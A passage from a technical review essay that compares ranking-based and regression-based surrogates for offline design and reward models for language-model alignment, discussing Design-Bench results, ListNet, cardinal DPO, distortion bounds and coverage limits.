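The regression network was also a weak baseline. Nobody tuned any of the surrogates, and the regression network would have been more accurate with all its predictions reversed. *Ranking Models for Bayesian Optimization*, a post about molecule discovery, describes a fairer comparison, in which the same neural networks were trained both by regression and on pairs. Each simulated search measured ten random molecules and then chose 100 more, one at a time. The networks trained on pairs often found more of the 100 best molecules early on, particularly where small changes in structure cause large jumps in a property. On smoother problems, a Gaussian process, a regression model that also estimates its own uncertainty, still performed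 well. Search success correlated with Kendall's τ, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of misordered ones, but not reliably with R², the usual measure of how well predicted values fit.

### Ranking in offline design

Offline optimisation is a harder test because no real evaluations correct the surrogate during the search. Many researchers had tried to improve offline surrogates by reducing their squared error on designs unlike the training data. Tan and colleagues asked whether reducing this error leads to better designs.

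The researchers used Design-Bench, a set of benchmark tasks that withholds the highest-scoring designs from the training data. For each task, they trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and measured the squared error on the withheld designs. They then ran gradient ascent on every surrogate and compared two rankings of the surrogates, one by squared error and one by the gold score of the best resulting design.

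They repeated the comparison with a measure of order. For each k, they calculated what fraction of the k withheld designs with the highest proxy scores belonged to the true top k. The average of this fraction over all values of k is called the area under the precision-coverage curve (AUPCC). It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about one half for a random one, because a random choice of k designs out of N contains, on average, a fraction k/N of the true top k.

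| Task | Correlation of low squared error with design quality | Correlation of high AUPCC with design quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (body shape of a simulated walker) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty (body shape of a robot) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor (critical temperature) | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA sequence of length 8) | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA sequence of length 10) | −0.57 | −0.09 |

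The ranking metric does better on every task, by 0.36 on average. On three of the five tasks squared error is worse than uninformative, because the surrogates with lower errors tended to produce worse designs. Even so, the ranking metric reaches 0.5 on only two tasks, and on TF-Bind-10 it has almost no relation to design quality. (For D'Kitty, the scatter plot in the paper gives 0.64 instead of 0.50.)

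Tan and colleagues then built a ranking surrogate, RaM. They drew 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs from the dataset, trained a network to rank the designs in each list, and used gradient ascent to find new designs. They compared 22 methods on the five tasks, scoring each by the best of 128 proposed designs. RaM had an average rank of 2.2 with the ListNet loss and 2.7 with the RankCosine loss. The next-best method averaged 5.9.

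In a more direct test, Tan and colleagues changed only the loss, replacing squared error with ListNet in nine existing methods. Across 45 comparisons, the score rose in 37, stayed the same in six and fell in two. Only five of the gains exceeded 5%. This is good evidence that a ranking loss helps, though usually only modestly.

RaM's much larger gains must therefore come partly from something else. On the Ant task, ordinary gradient ascent on a squared-error surrogate scored 0.273, and switching its loss to ListNet raised this only to 0.280. RaM scored 0.949 with ListNet, but it still scored 0.933 with squared error. Judging by the published scores, the squared-error version of RaM would have had an average rank of about third against the 20 rival methods, better than the average rank of any rival. Better ranking does not explain the Ant result either, because the two winning versions of RaM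 had AUPCC values of 0.47 and 0.49 on the withheld designs, no better than a random order.

### What the winning losses learn from

The theorem suggests that a surrogate can ignore the size of the gold scores, but both winning losses use it. Let yⱼ be the gold score of design j in a list and sⱼ the surrogate's score. ListNet turns each set of scores into probabilities and minimises the cross-entropy between them:

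ListNet loss = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(yᵢ) and qⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The loss is lowest when q equals p, which happens when every sⱼ equals yⱼ plus the same constant. A flexible enough ListNet surrogate therefore reproduces the gold scores up to a shift. The gaps between gold scores also determine how much weight each design gets. Gold scores of 1, 2 and 3 give target probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whereas scores of 1, 2 and 10, in the same order, give the best design a probability above 99.9%.

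RankCosine is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists of gold and surrogate scores. It reaches zero when the surrogate's scores are the gold scores multiplied by a positive number. Both losses are therefore closer to regression than to RankNet, and they differ from regression mainly in leaving one constant undetermined.

RankNet finished fourth when Tan and colleagues trained RaM with ten different losses. ListNet had an average rank of 2.0, RankCosine 3.2, squared error 3.9 and RankNet 4.4. ListMLE, another loss that uses only the order of the gold scores, averaged 6.0. The gap between RankNet and squared error is too small to mean much, because their scores on TF-Bind-8 were identical and on the other tasks they differed by less than the variation between random seeds. These results favour losses that compare designs within a list, but they do not show that discarding magnitudes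 improves the surrogate.

Order-only labels have a clear advantage when some measurements are badly wrong. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a gold score of x² and four measurements: 1 at x = 1, 3.7 at x = 1.9, 4.5 at x = 2.1, and a faulty reading of −12 at x = 2. The least-squares line through these points slopes downwards, although the true function rises. They report that RankCosine gives an upward slope here and in larger simulations. But the line that minimises the RankCosine loss also slopes downwards, because among straight lines, the predictions at the smallest angle to the measurements are a positive multiple of the least-squares predictions. The upward slopes probably come from stopping the numerical search too soon.

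RankNet has the robustness that the example was meant to show. It treats the faulty reading only as the lowest of the four, so the labels would be the same if the reading were −1,200. Subtracting the worse point's x from the better point's x in each of the six pairs gives differences that add up to 1.2. Because this sum is positive, the pairwise logistic loss falls as the slope increases from zero, and because the loss is convex, the best slope is positive.

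This advantage may not extend to unfamiliar designs. Tan and colleagues quote a bound under which the generalisation error of a linear ranking model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training lists. The bound assumes that new lists come from the same distribution as the training lists, which is not the case when an optimiser moves away from the data. Tan and colleagues report finding no theory that shows ranking losses order unfamiliar designs better than squared error does. Lyu and colleagues later addressed this question with their own error bounds.

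### Why gradient ascent needs a scale

RaM also has to put back some of the information that a ranking leaves out. If a surrogate makes no order errors, so that f̂ = h(f), and h is differentiable, the chain rule gives

∇f̂(x) = h′(f(x)) · ∇f(x)

Since h is increasing, h′ is never negative, and wherever it is positive the gradient points in the right direction, but the gradient's length depends on h. For example, multiplying a surrogate's scores by ten makes every step of gradient ascent ten times as long, so after a fixed number of steps the search ends at a different design.

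A step size that suits one ranking loss may therefore be far too large or too small for another. Tan and colleagues standardise the trained surrogate's scores, using the mean and standard deviation of its scores on the training data. Subtracting the mean does not affect the gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the scores about the same spread as those of a regression surrogate. This lets them reuse the step sizes and step counts that earlier researchers chose for regression, such as 200 steps of size 0.001 on the continuous tasks. Standardising raised ListNet's result on Ant from 0.932 to 0.949.

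The theorem guarantees that a surrogate without order errors has its maximum in the right place, but gradient ascent may not reach it in a fixed number of steps. Normalisation corrects a uniform stretching of the scores but not a curved rescaling, so the steps are short where h is nearly flat, and a search limited to 200 steps may stop well before the maximum.

### Order consistency in reward models

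Sun and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Let r₁ and r₂ be the true rewards of two responses, each to its own prompt, and r̂₁ and r̂₂ the learned rewards. They call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two responses,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

If a reward model orders every pair of candidates correctly, the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. Bradley-Terry training has a more demanding goal, which is to predict how often people will prefer one response to another. Sun and colleagues compare relying on order alone to ordinary classification, where overconfident networks are still useful because their answers are accurate. They say that a correct order is sufficient in settings such as sampling-based optimisation, including best-of-n, and contextual bandits, where an agent makes a single choice in each situation.

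Annotators make mistakes, so a model can only learn to agree with noisy labels. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right more often when the true gap between candidates is larger, and prove that close agreement with the labels then implies a mostly correct order. The guarantee requires very clean labels. For one choice of constants, a model that agrees with 99.5% of new labels must correctly order at least 70% of pairs, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are right less than about 97% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, and no model could match 99.5% of labels that noisy.

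We learn more about realistic labels from the experiments. Besides Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues tested a simpler method that labels each winning response 1 and each losing response 0, trains an ordinary classifier on the responses individually rather than in pairs, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, rather than a particular one.

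Sun and colleagues trained reward models in more than 12,000 set-ups, combining six language models, two sets of prompts (helpfulness and harmlessness), and various amounts and qualities of annotation. Existing reward models served as the gold standard and supplied the labels, with simulated error rates between 5% and 38%. To judge a trained reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement in gold score. The classifiers usually did better than Bradley-Terry, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

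These results support the claim that a reward model can be useful without modelling the probability of each comparison. They are weaker evidence about magnitudes, because both kinds of model learned only from winners and losers, not from the gold scores. Best-of-500 also uses only the order of the responses, so it is the kind of optimiser for which the argument should work. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because reinforcement learning would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for every set-up.

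They also compared responses to different prompts, which order consistency permits but which is rare in standard RLHF. Reward models trained on these comparisons gave larger improvements than models trained on pairs from the same prompt. They suggest that this is because two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make more mistakes. To test this, they trained reward models on pairs made from the two middle-ranked of ten responses to a prompt. These models often failed to improve the gold score at all, and comparing across prompts largely solved the problem. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts made little difference. Best-of-n chooses only among responses to the same prompt, so in these experiments the cross-prompt labels could help only by improving the order within each prompt.

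## The case that the size of a difference matters

Correctly ranking the responses to each prompt is not enough to rank policies. A policy answers many prompts, and a change that improves some answers often makes others worse, so the developer needs to know whether the improvements outweigh the declines. Whitfill and Slocum argue that a developer can't determine this from a record of wins and losses, however large and accurate.

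### Choosing between policies

Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on three prompts. On a medical question, model A gives sound advice and model B gives a dangerous answer. On the other two prompts, B's wording is slightly better. If the developer values these differences at 100, 0.2 and 0.2, A is better overall by 99.6, although B wins two of the three comparisons. Now suppose B's medical error is harmless and the difference is worth only 0.3. B is then better overall by 0.1, but the labels, which record only which answer is better on each prompt, are the same. An algorithm that receives only these labels must pick the same model both times, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

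Whitfill and Slocum generalise this argument by proving that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can return the most preferred model for every set of feasible models and every possible preference. Their proof requires only two models, each better on a different prompt, and two developers who rank the responses to each prompt the same way but disagree about which prompt matters more.

They assume that the developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Under these assumptions, the value of a model is the sum over prompts of its average reward on each. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ then express the same preferences over models exactly when

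r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, which is harmless because b(x) can differ between prompts. But the factor a must be the same for every prompt. Scaling rewards up on one prompt and down on another preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt, yet it can reverse the choice between models.

The argument also assumes that a model cannot give the best response to every prompt. If a developer could choose the response to each prompt separately, as best-of-n does, a correct order within each prompt would be enough. A trained network shares its parameters across prompts, so improving its responses to some prompts may make its responses to others worse. To show that this happens, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a training run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. This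 evidence is only suggestive, because the loss on a held-out example can also rise when its label is wrong or the model generalises badly.

The theorem doesn't establish how often an ordinal method will choose badly, or how much it will lose. It also doesn't concern resistance to exploitation, since every label in the example is correct and the developer chooses badly without any optimiser having found a flaw in a reward model. Conversely, a reward model with accurate magnitudes on familiar responses could still overrate unfamiliar ones.

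### Asking labellers what an improvement is worth

To measure how much better one response was than another, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. A $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, whereas a rating of 5 need not be worth five times a rating of 1. Five labellers gave over 25,000 judgements on response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that naming a price made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed about 67% of the time.

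Whitfill and Slocum used these prices in a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats τ · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the reward of response y and applies the pairwise logistic loss to it. The variant, cardinal DPO (CDPO), instead minimises the squared difference between the reward gap and the stated price w:

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

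On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the prices was 55.92% lower than DPO's. The prices therefore contain predictable information that DPO did not learn from the winners alone. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because CDPO is trained to minimise this error and DPO is not. Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair, but makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair. The prices' non-logistic distribution is therefore not evidence against Bradley-Terry, although Whitfill and Slocum treat it as such.

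Whitfill and Slocum ran three fine-tuning comparisons. In the simplest, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO, which uses only wins, did so in 83.3%. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

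Another comparison used a reward model as the gold standard. CDPO learned from its exact score differences and DPO only from the winners. CDPO's mean gold score was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. Human prices are much noisier than these labels, so the result is closer to a best case. The last comparison used the human prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
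|---|---|---|
| Preferred response chosen, all pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

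As the theory predicts, CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but more of the important ones. The differences are small, however, and depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for drift. With a weaker penalty, CDPO chose the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, but with a stronger one both chose it only 34% of the time, well below chance. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the gold score during training only in the comparison with a gold-standard reward model, and they used it to compare the two methods' gains, not to test whether further optimisation would lower the score.

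Labellers may not need to give numbers to show how strongly they prefer one response to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses the fact that people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. In tests with simulated annotators, it needed 61–83% as much data to match Bradley-Terry's performance. The labels are still a ranking, but they rank the differences between responses, which under suitable assumptions determines the rewards up to a linear transformation.

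### Whether label noise can supply the magnitudes

Defenders of ordinary reward models can reply that real labels are noisy, and that the gaps between scores can be recovered from win rates if the noise has the right form. Whitfill and Slocum answer that how often people choose a response doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements about the same value.

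Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add a more technical objection. Suppose the utility of a response is its worth in Bradley and Terry's original formula, where only the ratio of two worths affects the win rate. If two responses to one prompt have utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the better one wins 75% of the time. The win rate is the same on another prompt where the utilities are 0.09 and 0.03, so a developer can't tell from the labels that the gap is ten times larger on the first prompt. RLHF avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the worth as the reward. But both versions predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can establish whether the worth or its logarithm measures utility.

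Zhao and colleagues also prove that learning from preferences can fall short even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training. They treat fine-tuning as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use for which queries, when the model can't tell all the queries apart. For any algorithm that learns from preferences, there is an objective on which the best achievable model beats the one the algorithm produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

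Compromise strategies show how this can happen. Suppose strategy A earns 1, 1 and 0 on three queries, B earns 0, 0 and 1, and C earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for A, but it is never the best on any query and loses to A on two of the three. Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, where a model rechecks and revises its reasoning, is such a compromise. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the annotator on 50 questions, it usually preferred a direct correct answer to a correct answer with backtracking. As a practical remedy, they point to a result from voting theory that adding a few numerical ratings to the comparisons can keep the loss within a constant factor.

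### Annotators who disagree

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns one developer's preferences. When annotators disagree, leaving out how strongly they prefer each option can lead to the wrong ranking even for two responses to a single prompt. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the majority's preference is worth 1 point and the minority's 10, the majority's option is worse by 2.3 points on average. Under Bradley-Terry, it still wins 51.2% of comparisons, because even a very strong preference can only make the minority choose the other option almost every time. A reward model fitted to all the labels therefore ranks the majority's option first. The win rate would be the same if everyone preferred that option by 0.05 points.

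*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least two types of annotator and any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons cannot determine the ranking by average reward, however many are collected. If average reward is the gold score, the reward model's order is wrong, so the guarantee that a correct order is enough does not apply.

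DPO and ordinary reward models rank responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the other two at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium summary ranks first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others.

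The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives annotators see, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking of answers for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

A developer who knows who gave each label can recover the average reward. Suppose one annotator of every type judges each pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. The odds of a unanimous verdict for one response over the other are the product of the odds for each type, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' reward gaps, which is what is needed to calculate the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The ordinary reward model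 already agreed with the average reward 89.6% of the time, and the method raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained with DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

Another way is to ask the same person the same question several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by average utility from such data. The number of repeats needed for each user and task grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and one of the paper's methods needs a constant number on average. But these results assume that everyone has the same known level of noise and that repeated answers are independent, which they aren't if people remember their previous answer. Chatbot Arena's dataset from January 2024 had fewer than three votes per user across all questions.

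How much can ordinal methods lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

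(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The loss grows as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison label is equally likely to go either way. With β = 5, this happens if about 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. Each response then wins half its comparisons, so an algorithm can find the special one only by luck. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

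RLHF can do considerably worse than this bound. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least about β when β is large and there is no KL limit, and can grow exponentially with β when there is one. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, matches the bound exactly in both settings. NLHF uses the same kind of labels as RLHF, so much of RLHF's worst-case loss comes from fitting one set of scores to a divided population's choices, and would remain even if the fit were perfect.

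Distortion is lower in ordinary populations than in the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under NLHF, and 1.08 when the policy could depend on which groups a person belonged to.

### Training on pairs and absolute scores together

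If labels with magnitudes lead to better reward models, those models might also be harder to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, using a network with two outputs. One learns from pairs with the pairwise logistic loss. The other learns with a squared-error loss to predict absolute scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both shape the features that the outputs share.

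Zhang and colleagues optimised a 2-billion-parameter language model against this jointly trained reward model and several rivals, using PPO and best-of-n with n up to 405. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. On prompts like those in the reward model's training data, PPO against a plain Bradley-Terry model raised the gold score slowly and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. Best-of-n also lowered the gold score as n grew when the plain model was built on the smaller of two base models. When the jointly trained model was the proxy, the gold score kept rising under both methods. The jointly trained model also beat its rivals on prompts from a different source, although on those prompts the plain model showed no clear over-optimisation when built on the larger base model.

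GPT-4o judged two PPO policies on 500 prompts, one trained with the joint reward model and the other with the plain one. When the reward models had learned from 40,000 pairs, GPT-4o preferred the joint model's policy 75.7% of the time and the plain model's policy 23.8% of the time. With 400,000 pairs, the figures were 71.3% and 28.0%.

The absolute scores seem to have helped by making the joint model order responses more accurately. During optimisation, its pairwise output alone did about as well as the average of both outputs, so the policy did not need the attribute scores in its reward. After training on 40,000 pairs, the joint model ordered 72.9% of familiar test pairs correctly, against 68.8% for the plain model. On an unfamiliar test set, it ordered 77.4% correctly, against 70.3%. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the attribute model separately and averaged its scores with those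 of a pairwise model, the combination did worse than the plain pairwise model in best-of-n on unfamiliar prompts.

Besides magnitude, the attribute labels give the network information about which qualities a response has. In a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the same scored responses for both models and derived the pairwise labels from the attribute scores. Adding the scores to the pairwise labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 52.9% to 56.4%. This suggests that the scores contain useful information that the pairs omit, but both models were close to chance, and the study did not test whether the better one was harder to exploit.

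## The case that data and coverage set the limit

An optimiser searches for high scores among candidates that may be very different from the proxy's training data. If the proxy is unreliable there, it can misorder candidates as easily as it misjudges their value. On this view, the main limits on a proxy are how much data it has and how closely the data resemble the candidates the optimiser will reach. Lyu and colleagues develop this argument for offline design. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit for language models that holds however the reward model is fitted.

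### Ranking error far from the data

Lyu and colleagues count only the order errors most likely to mislead an optimiser. They call a design near-optimal if its gold score is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. The ranking error is the probability that the surrogate fails to rank a randomly drawn near-optimal design above a randomly drawn design that isn't near-optimal, so misordering two poor designs doesn't affect it.

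An offline dataset may contain no near-optimal designs, so the surrogate has to learn from other pairs. If it trains on pairs from m measured designs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ranking error ≤ training error + 2 · complexity + 3 · √(log(1/δ) / 2m) + shift

The training error is the share of training pairs in the wrong order. Complexity measures how well surrogates of the chosen type can fit random labels, so it is higher for flexible models. The square-root term allows for an unrepresentative sample. With δ = 0.05, it adds 0.37 for 100 designs and 0.04 for 10,000. The shift is the largest gap that any surrogate of the chosen type can have between its error on the pairs that matter and its error on pairs like those in the training data. Measuring more designs of the same kind shrinks the square-root term but doesn't change the shift.

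Lyu and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most L for each unit that the designs in a pair move. The shift is then at most L times the sum of two Wasserstein distances. A Wasserstein distance is the average distance that designs must move to turn one collection into another. The first is between the better designs in the training pairs and the near-optimal designs, and the second is between the worse designs in those pairs and all designs that are not near-optimal.

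A final version of the bound replaces the distance to the near-optimal designs with their average distance from the nearest training design, plus a correction for the spread of the data. The proof sets this correction to D, the greatest distance between any two training designs, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose the loss is at least 1 for any order error and near 0 for two training designs that the surrogate ranks correctly. Swapping the two designs moves each by at most D and raises the loss by about 1, so L must be at least about 1/(2D). Multiplied by L, the correction therefore adds at least about one half to the bound, which is the error rate of guessing the order at random.

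Lyu and colleagues conclude that offline optimisation is fundamentally unreliable when good designs lie far from the data. Their upper bound on the error rises with distance from the data, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the actual error could stay well below the bound.

### Comparing the bounds for ranking and regression

Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound for surrogates trained on squared error. Suppose the gold scores of a near-optimal design and any other design always differ by at least γ. If a surrogate misorders such a pair, at least one of its two predictions must be wrong by γ/2 or more, so a surrogate with a small squared error can't misorder many pairs. This leads to

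ranking error ≤ (8/γ²) · (training squared error + 2 · complexity + 3 · √(log(1/δ) / 2m))

The factor 8/γ² can be very large. If gold scores run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.1, the factor is 800, and the bound is below 1 only if the terms in brackets sum to less than 0.00125. For a continuous objective, γ may have to be zero because some designs lie just inside the near-optimal set and others just outside it, and the bound is then infinite. Lyu and colleagues infer that ranking provably beats regression when γ is small, the ranking surrogate fits its training pairs well and the shift is moderate.

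The inference fails because a larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger error. For example, a regression surrogate whose predictions are all exactly 1 too high has a squared error of 1. With γ = 0.1, the bound is then at least 800, but the surrogate makes no order errors.

The two bounds also make different assumptions about the data. The regression bound has no shift term because its proof assumes that half the training designs are drawn from the near-optimal designs and half from the rest. An offline dataset without near-optimal designs doesn't meet this assumption. Adding the missing term would make the regression bound even larger, so the omission doesn't favour ranking, but it makes it easy to miss that a shift in the data threatens both kinds of surrogate. The experiments in which Tan and colleagues changed only the loss are better evidence for ranking than the bounds are, but the gains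 were usually small.

### The Branin function and Design-Bench

If the shift is the main source of error, training on pairs that resemble the ones that matter should help. Lyu and colleagues do this with distribution-aware ranking (DAR). It splits the dataset into the best 20% of designs and the rest. Nine in ten training pairs match a design from the top group with one from the rest, and the others pair two designs from the top group. The labels record only which design is better, and the loss falls to zero once the model scores the better one 0.4 points higher. DAR can give more weight to the best designs in the dataset, but it cannot bring the dataset any closer to good designs that nobody has measured.

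In the first test of DAR, surrogates were trained on only the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a two-dimensional test problem with three equally good optima. A surrogate trained on squared error produced a flattened landscape and missed high-scoring regions, while DAR recovered all three peaks. A second test measured how often each surrogate ranked one of the top 5% of designs below a poorer design, considering only poorer designs within a distance d of the training data. As d increased, this error rate rose for the squared-error surrogate, for RaM (the ranking method of Tan and colleagues) and for DAR, which had the lowest rate throughout.

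This experiment varies how far the poor designs are from the data, whereas the theory emphasises the distance of the good ones. The failure still matters for optimisation, because all three surrogates ranked more poor designs above good ones when the comparison included designs further from the data. Training on order reduced these errors, but they still increased with distance.

On the five Design-Bench tasks, Lyu and colleagues compared seven methods by the best of 128 proposed designs. The table gives their average ranks.

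| Method | Approach | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| DAR | Ranking, with more weight on the best designs | 1.6 |
| RaM | Ranking within random lists | 2.6 |
| ROOT | Learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones | 3.0 |
| Match-OPT | Fits the objective's gradient | 4.0 |
| PGS | Learns a policy to guide the search | 5.4 |
| GTG | Generates sequences of improving designs | 5.6 |
| FGM | Exploits structure in the objective | 5.8 |

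The comparison has no surrogate trained on plain squared error, so it can't show how much of DAR's success comes from ranking. DAR's lead over RaM is also small and depends on its margin setting. On every task, their scores differ by at most 0.011, which is less than the spread in RaM's scores on that task. When Lyu and colleagues reduced DAR's margin from 0.4 to 0.1, DAR scored below RaM on four tasks and tied on the fifth.

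### Limits for every algorithm

Stronger evidence that data can be the limiting factor comes from impossibility proofs by Balkanski, Singer and others, which Qian and colleagues review. One concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. A greedy algorithm that can query the objective always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and a model trained on samples can learn to predict the coverage of almost any choice of sets. Yet no algorithm with only a realistic number of samples can guarantee any constant fraction of the best coverage, whichever distribution the samples come from. Similarly, for some convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm limited to such samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum.

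In these constructions, the optimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables. The samples reveal enough about the grouping to predict most values, but they don't reveal the part that determines the optimum. These results apply to ranking methods too. The samples include exact gold scores, and an algorithm that looks only at their order has less information, so it can't do better.

The proofs concern worst cases. Qian and colleagues prove that for several standard problems, it is enough for a surrogate to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. These include gradient descent on convex functions and greedy search on a class of problems that includes maximum coverage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey of the statistics of RLHF, similarly argues that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will seek out, as well as predict the existing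 labels.

Small datasets cause problems even for surrogates that don't try to match absolute values. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) estimated the gradient of a four-dimensional test function from progressively smaller subsets of an 8,000-sample dataset, and the error grew considerably. They propose training first on synthetic functions that resemble the real objective near the data, which helps if the functions also resemble it elsewhere.

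Language models have a similar problem with responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well the reference policy π₀ covers a better policy π by the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from π. If π keeps only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, this number, C, is 100. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there are a gold score and a reward model for which the algorithm falls short of a better policy by at least

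¼ · √C · e

A reward model with a low average error can still have large errors on rare responses. With C = 100 and e = 0.02, it could be wrong by 0.2 on the best 1% of responses and exactly right on the rest. The formula then gives a shortfall of at least 0.05. Some reward models with the same e do no harm. For example, errors that affect only the scale of the scores are harmless when the optimiser is best-of-n.

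Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. As n grows, it reaches rarer responses, on which the reward model's errors can be larger, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall grows roughly as √n · e. They propose an alternative that avoids this growth. Instead of always taking the top response, it samples responses with probabilities proportional to how far their rewards exceed a threshold, so it uses the size of the rewards, which best-of-n ignores. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the alternative showed no such decline.

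### How much a set of comparisons can improve a policy

Aouad and colleagues ask how the achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response a candidate answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the gold scores or of the prompt that will follow. The policy then sees the labels and the candidates and picks a response, but its KL divergence from a reference policy that knows nothing about the gold scores must not exceed K. However the developer uses the labels, the expected gain in gold score over the reference policy is at most

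σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof deals with the KL budget and the data separately. Because the reference policy's choice doesn't depend on the gold scores, the gold score of that choice is normally distributed around the mean. A standard inequality then limits the gain of any policy within the KL budget to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The tightest limit is σ√(2K), reached at t = √(2K)/σ.

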